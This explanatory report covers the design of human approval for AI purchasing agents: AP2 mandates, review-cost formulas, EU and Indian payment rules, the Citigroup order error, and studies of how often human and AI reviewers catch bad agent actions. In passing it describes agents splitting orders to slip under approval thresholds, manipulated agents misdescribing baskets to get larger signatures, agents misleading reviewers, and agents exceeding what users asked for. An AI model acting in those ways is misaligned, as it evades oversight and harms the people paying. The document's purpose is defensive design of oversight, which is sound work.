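### From the trigger to the payment

Suppose the agent finds a suitable lamp for $140. A sound approval process would have these steps:

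1. The payment software takes the shop's total, including tax and delivery, and compares it with the caps and then with the $100 threshold. Checking the caps first saves the manager from approving a purchase that will fail anyway.
2. The software pauses the purchase and reserves $140 of the month's budget. With a card, this has to happen before the agent pays, because the issuer won't wait for a person to decide.
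3. The manager sees the shop, the goods, the quantity and the full price. It also helps to see the request that led to the purchase.
4. The manager proves their identity, for example with a fingerprint, and approves or rejects the purchase.
5. The software records the approval for this basket, this amount and this shop, and sends the payment.

The details on the confirmation screen should come from the shop, because a mistaken or manipulated agent may describe the basket wrongly. In a sample request in AP2's documentation, for one Holland Lop rabbit at $150, the screen shows the merchant's name, the total and a table of items with quantities and prices.

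In that sample, the agent's request contains the text for the screen separately from the mandates the user signs, so the screen's software has to check that they match. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could show the user a $150 rabbit and get a signature for a $1,500 payment.

An approval button is weak protection if the agent can press it. An agent that works in the manager's browser may already be logged in as the manager, so approval should require a fingerprint or a PIN on a device the agent can't control.

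An approval should also cover only what the manager saw. If the lamp's price rises to $149 before the agent pays, the software should ask again. European payment law has a similar principle. According to Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, a bank that authenticates a payer must also make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.

The firm should keep a record of who approved what, and when. In *AI agents and security*, written for Visa, Beery says that agents in the most advanced trials of business payments already cannot spend without such a record.

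### When nobody answers

If the manager doesn't respond, the software should normally cancel the purchase and release the reserved money. To lose fewer purchases this way, the firm can send a reminder or name a second approver.

An approval also needs an expiry time, or the agent might use it weeks later. The expiry time is optional in an AP2 closed mandate, so the firm's software may have to set one.

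Some payment systems make a charge unless the customer opts out. Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), a set of rules for recurring payments, the issuer must notify the customer of the merchant, amount and time at least 24 hours before each charge. The customer can opt out of that payment or the whole arrangement, but must authenticate to do so.

This works well for a monthly bill, because the customer has already approved the seller and the arrangement. It would be a poor default for a purchasing agent that picks new shops and products, because every purchase within the caps would go through if the manager went on vacation.

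### How AP2 returns a purchase to the user

A shop or payment company may be unable to tell whether a purchase fits the user's mandate. AP2 has four errors for a mandate that a company doesn't accept, and two of them leave the agent another way to complete the purchase:

| Error | Meaning | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| "invalid_credential" | The mandate fails verification, for example because of a bad signature | The attempt ends |
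| "invalid_mandate" | The mandate doesn't allow this purchase | The attempt ends |
| "unresolved_constraint" | The company doesn't recognize a limit or can't check it | The user can approve the final purchase directly |
| "mandates_not_supported" | The company doesn't accept mandates for this purchase | The user can go through an ordinary checkout |

Suppose the manager signs an open mandate for toner and the agent's software adds a custom limit, such as delivery by Friday. The shop's software doesn't recognize the limit, so it returns "unresolved_constraint". The agent's software then shows the manager the finished basket, with the delivery date if the shop provides it. If the manager approves, the trusted screen produces closed mandates with the manager's signature, and the shop no longer has to interpret the limit.

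AP2 allows this route but doesn't require it, so the agent's developer has to build it. If the developer leaves it out, the purchase fails.

The error does not turn AP2's maximum price into a confirmation threshold. If a mandate allows up to $100 and the agent tries to buy a $140 lamp, the credential provider can check the limit and the purchase exceeds it, so the natural response is "invalid_mandate", which ends the attempt. For the manager to approve the lamp, the firm's own software has to check the price and request approval before the agent presents any mandate.

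Under AP2, a merchant can also bring the user back, for example if it isn't sure it can meet the request because the user didn't specify an exact product. When the user is present, the issuer or another company involved can also demand an extra identity check.

### Working out a threshold

A review is worth its cost if it saves more money, on average, than it takes to carry out:

p × d × s × x > c

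Here:

- p is the chance that the purchase is bad.
- d is the share of bad purchases that the reviewer catches.
- s is the share of the purchase's value that the firm would otherwise lose, after any returns or refunds.
- x is the price.
- c is the cost of one review.

Suppose a review takes three minutes and the manager's time costs $40 an hour, so c is $2. If 2% of purchases are bad, the manager catches half of them, and the firm would lose half the value of each one, a review pays above:

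x = 2 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5) = $400

The office agent can't spend more than $200 at once, so under these assumptions no review is worth the manager's time. Checking the $140 lamp would save an average of 70 cents and cost $2.

The result depends heavily on how often the agent makes mistakes:

| Share of purchases that are bad | Price above which a review pays |
|---|---|
| 1% | $800 |
| 2% | $400 |
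| 4% | $200 |
| 8% | $100 |
| 23% | About $35 |

The firm's $100 threshold therefore covers its cost only if at least 8% of purchases are bad. The last row uses the share of runs in Visa's shopping benchmark that ended in a purchase but failed the test. That share is probably too high for routine office supplies, since some of those purchases may have been right.

The firm could estimate its own rate by checking every purchase for a while, but a reliable estimate would require many purchases. If it finds one bad purchase in 50, the estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%, which would put the threshold below $80. A threshold of $100 is therefore a reasonable precaution for a new agent, and the firm can raise it as evidence builds up.

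### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that bad purchases happen by chance, but a dishonest seller can choose the price. A seller who guesses the $100 threshold can charge $99. The threshold still limits each such theft to $100. If the firm removed it because ordinary mistakes were rare, the seller could take up to $200 at a time.

Mistakes can also repeat. The $40 of labels that the office agent orders every Monday is too small to justify a review by itself, since checking one order would save an average of 20 cents. But if nobody notices for a year, the mistake costs $2,080. A review of the first order could prevent all the later ones, and its average saving would then be:

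0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $2,080 = $10.40

Some bad purchases can cost the firm more than their price. If the agent buys a nonrefundable $150 train ticket for the wrong day, the firm loses $150 and may also have to pay an extra $150 for a last-minute replacement. If it does, the loss is twice the price, so s is 2 and a review is worth its cost for purchases above $100, even if only 2% of purchases are bad.

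Faster payments may make mistakes harder to reverse. Beery reports that cross-border business payments normally take two to five days to settle, but that trials with agents completed them in under five minutes. A firm that used to catch some errors during settlement would have to catch them before paying.

Waiting for approval can also cost money. If a $30 discount has a 10% chance of expiring before the manager responds, waiting adds an average of $3 to the $2 cost of the review, which raises the threshold from $400 to $1,000. For a purchase like this, the firm would do better to let the manager approve a maximum price in advance.

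### Triggers other than price

A firm can use the same formula to decide when a cheap purchase needs approval. The table keeps the cost of a review at $2 and assumes that the manager catches half of all bad purchases. The other figures are illustrative:

| Purchase | Chance that it is bad | Share of value lost | Price above which a review pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner from the usual shop | 2% | 50% | $400 |
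| Custom printing that the shop won't take back | 2% | 100% | $200 |
| First order from an unknown shop | 10% | 80% | $50 |

An unknown shop may never deliver, and if it doesn't, a refund is less likely than from a known shop. The firm could have a manager approve any first order above $50, or every first order if that is simpler. Once the manager has approved the shop and the goods have arrived, later orders can follow the ordinary threshold.

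A subscription needs approval because its first payment is only part of its total cost. A $40 monthly subscription left unreviewed for a year costs $480, which is above the $400 threshold. India's rules similarly require the customer to authenticate the first payment of a recurring series, however small, and any later change to the arrangement.

Other useful triggers include a new delivery address, which may mean a thief is redirecting the goods, and a gift card, which is easy to resell and hard to recover. The agent should also ask before accepting a substitute for the product the manager requested.

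In business purchasing, the terms of a contract may matter more than the amount spent. Mastercard describes an imagined company whose agent handles routine payments but refers one invoice to the finance director because the supplier's service falls outside the contract terms. A price threshold would flag that invoice only if it were large.

Ordinary code should check these triggers where it can. It can easily check a seller against a list of those the firm has paid before, but it may have trouble recognizing a free trial that turns into a paid subscription. If the code can't determine whether a purchase will recur, it should ask a person to confirm the purchase.

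### Splitting an order to stay below the threshold

The office agent can avoid the $100 threshold by splitting a purchase. If the manager asks for two $90 lamps, a single order for both costs $180 and needs approval, but two separate $90 orders don't.

A purchase can be split without the agent intending any deception. A shop may handle the lamps as separate orders because they come from different warehouses. An agent that has learned that orders above $100 take longer may also split them to finish sooner.

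A cumulative threshold counts earlier purchases that nobody approved. The software asks when:

unapproved purchases so far + new purchase > $100

The first lamp costs $90 and needs no approval. The second would bring the total to $180, so the software asks the manager to approve it. Once the manager does, the running total resets to zero.

The firm has to decide which purchases to add together:

| What the software adds up | Two $90 orders from one shop on the same day | Two $90 orders from different shops on the same day | Two $90 orders three days apart |
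|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases from each shop over 24 hours | Asks | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |
| All purchases over 24 hours | Asks | Asks | Doesn't ask |
| All purchases since the last approval | Asks | Asks | Asks |

Applying the threshold to total spending since the last approval gives the strongest protection. A $100 threshold then lets the agent spend at most $100 before a person has to approve something. If the threshold applied only to individual purchases, the agent could spend the whole $1,000 monthly budget in small orders without asking anyone. The software must also reserve money for purchases in progress, or two $90 orders placed at the same moment could both go through without approval.

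The disadvantage of this cumulative threshold is that it interrupts the manager more often. If the agent makes ten $60 purchases a month, an ordinary $100 threshold never requires approval, while the cumulative one requires it for every second purchase. At $2 per review, the manager's time costs $10 a month. A 24-hour count would interrupt less often but would let an agent avoid review by spreading its purchases over several days.

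AP2's checkout mandates block one way of splitting a purchase. If the manager allows two lamps in an open mandate that lists the goods, both must be in the same basket. The designers say a future version could allow separate baskets but would need a way to prevent duplicate orders. Until then, the rule also blocks sensible splits, such as buying one lamp from each of two shops that have only one left.

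### The European Union's €30 exemption

European banks have used a cumulative threshold for years. EU law generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments. The customer must provide two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical characteristic, such as a fingerprint.

*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical rules, lets a payment company skip this authentication for an online payment of up to €30. The customer's earlier payments since last authenticating must also either total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

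According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, similar limits on contactless payments in shops are meant to keep small payments convenient while limiting the risk.

The limits allow slightly more spending than they appear to, because they count only earlier payments. A customer who has made four payments of €25, totaling €100, can still make another of €30, bringing the total to €130. If the company counts the number of payments instead, the customer can make six payments of €30, or €180 in total. A firm setting its own cumulative threshold can avoid this by including the new purchase in the sum, as in the formula above.

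Counting payments also causes needless checks on very small purchases. When the rules were still a proposal, Margreet Lommerts of the retailers' association Ecommerce Europe complained that a customer buying six songs at €0.99 each would have to authenticate the sixth, The Paypers reported. A company that tracks the total spent could let the same customer buy about a hundred songs before authenticating. The office should therefore base its checks on the dollars spent rather than the number of orders.

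#### Does the exemption apply to agents?

According to the law firm Ashurst, EU and UK rules require strong authentication when an agent starts a payment for a customer, unless an exemption applies. An agent could therefore use the €30 exemption, but an €84 cartridge would need authentication or a different exemption. The rules also require strong authentication when the agent sets up a mandate for payments that the merchant will start later.

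The law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers strong authentication impossible if an agent makes payments without any direct contact with the customer. On consent, Taylor Wessing's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026) says a bank's contract can generally let a customer agree in advance to a series of payments by an agent.

These views are compatible because consent and authentication are different requirements. A manager could consent to a month of toner purchases and authenticate once, when signing the permission. It is unclear whether that authentication covers each later payment. Solicitors Journal asks whether a bank would be checking the customer's identity or the agent's delegated authority at that point.

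Pinsent Masons expects new rules because the existing ones assume that a human starts each payment. Freshfields (2026) adds that payment companies have to decide whether they can make sure an agent's payments match the customer's instructions, which strong authentication alone does not do. For example, a customer can enter the correct PIN and still end up paying for a printer cartridge that doesn't fit.

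These questions had little practical effect in early 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in March that agent payments in the EU were still at the pilot stage, although companies aimed to launch full services as early as that year.

#### The new EU payment rules

The €30 exemption still applied in early December 2026, but the EU was close to replacing the law behind it. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the new Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to 0 on October 29 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee backed it on December 1, and the final vote was due on December 14 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

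Payment companies will then have time to prepare, because the regulation's measures will take effect 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. In April, Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) predicted that the rules would apply from the first half of 2028, assuming the EU published them by early summer 2026. The EU did not, so mid-June 2028 is now about the earliest possible date, and most of the rules may apply later that year.

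### India's limits for recurring payments

India's rules, which the Reserve Bank updated in April 2026, set a much higher threshold for a narrower group of payments. After the customer authenticates the first payment in a series, later payments of up to ₹15,000 (less than $200) can go through without further authentication. The threshold is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund investments and credit card bills.

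The higher threshold makes sense because the customer already knows the seller and receives a notice before nearly every charge. If the amount varies, the customer can also set a maximum for each payment. Unlike the EU's rules, these have no cumulative limit, so several charges of ₹15,000 could each pass without authentication if the customer's arrangement with the seller allowed them.

Payments under these arrangements are exempt from any other limits the customer has set. A customer who caps a card at ₹5,000 per purchase therefore can't count on that cap to stop a ₹12,000 recurring charge. The customer has to set the maximum in the arrangement itself.

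The rules cover recurring payments by card, prepaid account or UPI (India's instant payment system), and don't mention AI agents. If an agent arranged a subscription, the user would have to authenticate the first payment. But one approval wouldn't allow an agent to make unrelated purchases from different shops.

### When agents ask today, and what users will delegate

As Mastercard reports, consumer agents still generally leave the final decision to the user. This amounts to a confirmation threshold of $0.

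A low confirmation threshold can make sense when the user is already looking at the screen. If checking the basket takes ten seconds, the review costs about 11 cents at $40 an hour, and with a 2% error rate it is worth doing for any purchase above about $22. The same check costs far more if the agent has to interrupt someone in a meeting, so a firm could reasonably set a lower threshold for when the user is present than for when they are away.

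Surveys suggest that most people want to keep this final approval. In a 16-country survey by the consulting firm Accenture, which Mastercard cites, most respondents were open to an agent's help with shopping, but only 9% were open to letting it buy independently. Mastercard's own research suggests that more than two thirds of consumers don't yet trust AI agents. Their main concerns are privacy, security and loss of control. The ability to override, cancel or reverse an agent's actions is one of the things that would increase their trust.

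These answers are a weak guide to where a threshold should be. The Accenture survey covered kinds of task, such as helping to find a product or completing a purchase. Someone who generally rejects letting an agent buy independently might still let it buy a $10 pack of paper. People's answers may also change once they have used an agent for a while.

Mastercard expects users to start by delegating repetitive chores such as grocery shopping, insurance renewals and managing subscriptions, and to keep many expensive or personal purchases for themselves. This forecast comes from a company that would profit from more agent payments. Some of these chores may still need the user's approval. Groceries are cheap and most mistakes are small, but an insurance renewal can commit the user for a year, and a mistake in the coverage may cost far more than the premium.

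## Whether human approval catches bad purchases

A confirmation threshold helps only if the person reviewing purchases rejects the bad ones. In experiments with AI agents, reviewers let many bad actions through. Even a professional can click past hundreds of warnings, as happened in a trading error at Citigroup in 2022.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the order came to $444 billion.

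The trader checked the total in a field whose data feed was down. The software substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with a single click, without reading the whole list. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

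| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended after selling began | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup sold so little of the basket partly because its software was spreading the sales over the day. After 11 minutes, the trader noticed a fast-growing position on another screen, and he cancelled the order about three minutes later. By then, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4%.

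Citigroup's monitoring staff did not catch the error. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and its replacement did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

The hard blocks worked even though the trader hadn't read them, but they applied only to individual stocks and allowed up to $2 billion for each. In 2022, Citigroup's New York desk had a $4 billion hard block on whole baskets, which would have stopped the entire order. The London desk got the same block 11 days after the error.

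Even a $4 billion limit would not stop an order ten times too large, because the limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell. The office agent's $200 cap would likewise allow a $140 lamp that nobody wants, so someone still has to reject it.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

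Many users stop reviewing each action as they gain experience. New users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to more than 40% by their 750th session, according to Blockchain News's report on an Anthropic study. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step. The study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, republished by The Greek Courier), notes that some may also have wanted fewer requests from the start and only later changed the default setting.

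A 97% approval rate may seem careless, but most requests may deserve approval. Suppose two managers each review 1,000 purchases, of which 20 are bad:

| | Bad purchases rejected | Good purchases rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful manager | 20 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 97% |
| Careless manager | 0 of 20 | 30 of 980 | 97% |

To tell these managers apart, the firm needs to know what share of known bad purchases each one rejects. It also needs the share of good purchases each one approves, because a manager who rejected everything would catch every bad purchase.

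A firm can measure how often a manager catches bad purchases by planting some among the real requests, such as toner for a printer the firm doesn't own. The payment software must cancel the planted purchases even if the manager approves them. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the manager rejects 10 of 20 planted purchases, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%.

### What reviewers catch in experiments

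In an Anthropic coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission request partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a wrong click. People spending their own money might be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with AI review, so it had an interest in a low figure.

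Researchers noticed this habit long before AI agents existed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, cite studies from 2010 to 2013 in which few people paid attention to permission screens and many accepted familiar-looking dialogs without much thought. The newer experiments measure how many of an agent's bad actions people stop. They also cover requests that can look harmless because the mistake happened several steps earlier, a problem ordinary warnings rarely had. For example, a request to buy a $140 lamp from the usual shop may look fine even if the agent changed the delivery address earlier.

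People did better when supervising everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent for a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Yan compared three ways of controlling the agent:

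| | Person approves every action | AI approves some actions and refers the rest | Person sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved $12 travel insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved a $25 airport lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

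Of the 35 people who set rules, 31 chose "ask" for spending money, rather than "allow" or "never". They then approved most of the unrequested purchases. Even if the other four had blocked all spending, 54% of the rule-setting group would still have bought the insurance, compared with 35% of those who approved every action.

Some people may have wanted travel insurance once the agent suggested it, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. But an agent that keeps suggesting small extras could still use up much of a budget.

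A supervisor can also miss the agent's mistakes by following its work too closely. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how people handled 16 manipulative website designs when using the sites themselves and when watching recordings of an agent using them. Supervising helped with ten of the designs and hurt with two. Supervisors avoided harmful preselected options 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. They avoided hidden information only 33% of the time, compared with 20% for people working alone. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

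The supervisors often did well because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. But they tended to look only at the product the agent had picked. One participant, for example, accepted a trash bag and later realized it might be too small. An approval request for a single product has the same weakness, because the manager doesn't see the alternatives.

Bad purchases are especially hard to notice when nothing appears to go wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which passed the automatic checks. They found and fixed only 28 of 71 such faults (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager's confidence in a purchase is therefore weak evidence that the purchase is good.

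A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without faults came in between. Eleven faults are too few to show how quickly the effect fades.

Reviewers have a harder job if the agent itself misleads them. In *Are You Sure?*, an experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that the agent was misleading them. The study also found that effective warnings interrupt people and are easy to check.

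If the manager catches 13.6% of bad purchases instead of half, the confirmation threshold the firm should set rises from the $400 calculated earlier to about $1,470.

### What a useful approval screen shows

Better information helps reviewers catch more. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or reject an agent's actions in email, document and purchasing tasks. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

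| What the screen showed | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

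The last two screens contained the same facts, and the difference in bad approvals between them could be due to chance, so the results are stronger evidence for showing the user's instruction and the earlier steps than for any particular layout. Reviewers may do worse in an office, where far fewer than half of the requests are bad and people have less reason to be suspicious.

Suppose the office manager asks for one toner cartridge at about $84, and the agent puts two in the basket and accepts a subscription. The approval screen could show:

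| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | One black toner cartridge, about $84 |
| Total price | $168 today, including tax and delivery |
| Payee | The shop's name, and a note that the firm has never bought from it |
| Recurring charges | $84 a month until someone cancels |
| Departures from the instruction | One extra cartridge and a subscription |
| Budget left this month | $432 of $1,000 after this purchase |

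The departures should be near the top because the manager most needs to judge those. Citigroup's final box showed the correct total, but the trader had to notice that $196 billion was far too much. A note that the order was about 3,400 times the intended amount would have been harder to miss.

Software can easily compare quantities and prices if the firm records the instruction in a structured form, but it may need a language model to judge whether a product matches a vague request. In that case, the screen should link to the product page and the manager's original words so the manager can check the model's conclusion. If the software can't determine whether a charge will recur, the screen should show "unknown" instead of leaving the line blank.

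Supervisors in the study by Tang and colleagues also wanted more help choosing. One asked to see the top three options before confirming, and another wanted the agent to highlight important terms. For the toner, the screen could also show the two next-best offers with their full prices.

Technical details alone are a poor basis for judging a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents that work on computer files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. A purchase request that lists only an order number and a payment token would be just as hard to judge.

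A clearer screen can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found an agent's errors faster with a new interface but no more accurately, and they were more confident when they missed one. A firm that redesigns its approval screen should test it with planted bad purchases before deciding it works better.

### Reviewing 200 requests a day

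Careful review takes time. At 30 seconds each, 200 requests a day take:

200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes

The small office would never have this many reviews, but a company with dozens of agents might. At $40 an hour, they would cost about $67 a day. People may go faster, though. Yan's participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace the reviews would take 26 minutes, but people would have little time to compare a basket with an instruction.

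The company has several ways to reduce the work. The estimates below assume that four of the 200 purchases are bad and that a person catches half of the bad ones they see:

| Method | Person's time per day | Bad purchases stopped per day |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 100 minutes | 2 |
| Raise the threshold so that 60 requests remain | 30 minutes | 0.6 |
| Review 20 groups of ten, at 90 seconds per group | 30 minutes | 2, if accuracy doesn't fall |
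| Review one request in five at random | 20 minutes | 0.4 |
| AI reviews everything and a person decides on what it flags | 2 minutes | 1.7 |
| AI reviews everything and blocks what it flags | None | 3.3 |

#### Raising the threshold

The estimate for a higher threshold assumes that cheap and expensive purchases are equally likely to be bad. Raising the threshold looks better when measured in dollars, because the remaining requests are for the largest purchases. It would look even better if people paid more attention when they saw fewer requests, as the decline in Anthropic's test suggests they might. But fewer requests don't guarantee closer attention. Yan's participants with rules saw fewer requests than those asked to approve everything, yet they approved more of the unrequested purchases.

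#### Grouping requests

Grouping purchases lets a person see them side by side, which makes it easier to spot duplicates such as three orders for the same toner. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask a person to approve a whole plan at once instead of each step. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people examine plans more closely, although they may reject a plan just because they want to change it.

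The company should group purchases before paying for them and let the manager reject each one separately. Citigroup's pop-up grouped 711 warnings and let the user override most of them with one button. Checking only at the end of a task also has drawbacks. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, two of which involved hotel bookings. Some had expected the agent to correct itself later.

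#### Sampling

Random sampling is a weak way to stop bad purchases, because four out of five never reach a person. It is more useful for measuring how often agents make mistakes, and the reviews can happen after payment so they don't delay orders. The company could review every purchase from new shops, where the risk is highest, and sample the rest.

#### Review by a second AI system

AI review has the best results so far, but those results come from coding. In Anthropic's test, the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for people. People caught six commands that the AI missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

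The AI did slightly worse on real cases. Anthropic reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The last two rows of the table use these rates. Nobody has shown that they hold for purchases, where the reviewer would have to judge prices and products instead of commands.

Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A purchase reviewer could easily make the same mistake. If the manager writes "get what we need for Friday's meeting", it isn't clear whether that covers a $90 fruit basket.

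The company also has to decide what happens to a flagged purchase. In Yan's experiment, the AI reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, along with 3 of the 11 actions that the task required. People then approved 46% of the unrequested ones. Blocking everything the AI flagged would have stopped all seven, but also the three required actions. For office supplies, a sensible compromise is to block a flagged purchase by default and let the manager restore it by giving a reason. Giving a reason takes more effort than clicking "OK", and a good purchase that the AI blocks by mistake is usually only delayed.

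*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 research papers and open-source systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer AI review as the only alternative to constant approval requests, and that users can't always control it. A firm that buys one of these agents can still test the AI reviewer by planting bad purchases. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with its AI reviewer when stakes are high, so a company might let AI review $40 orders and have a person check $4,000 ones.
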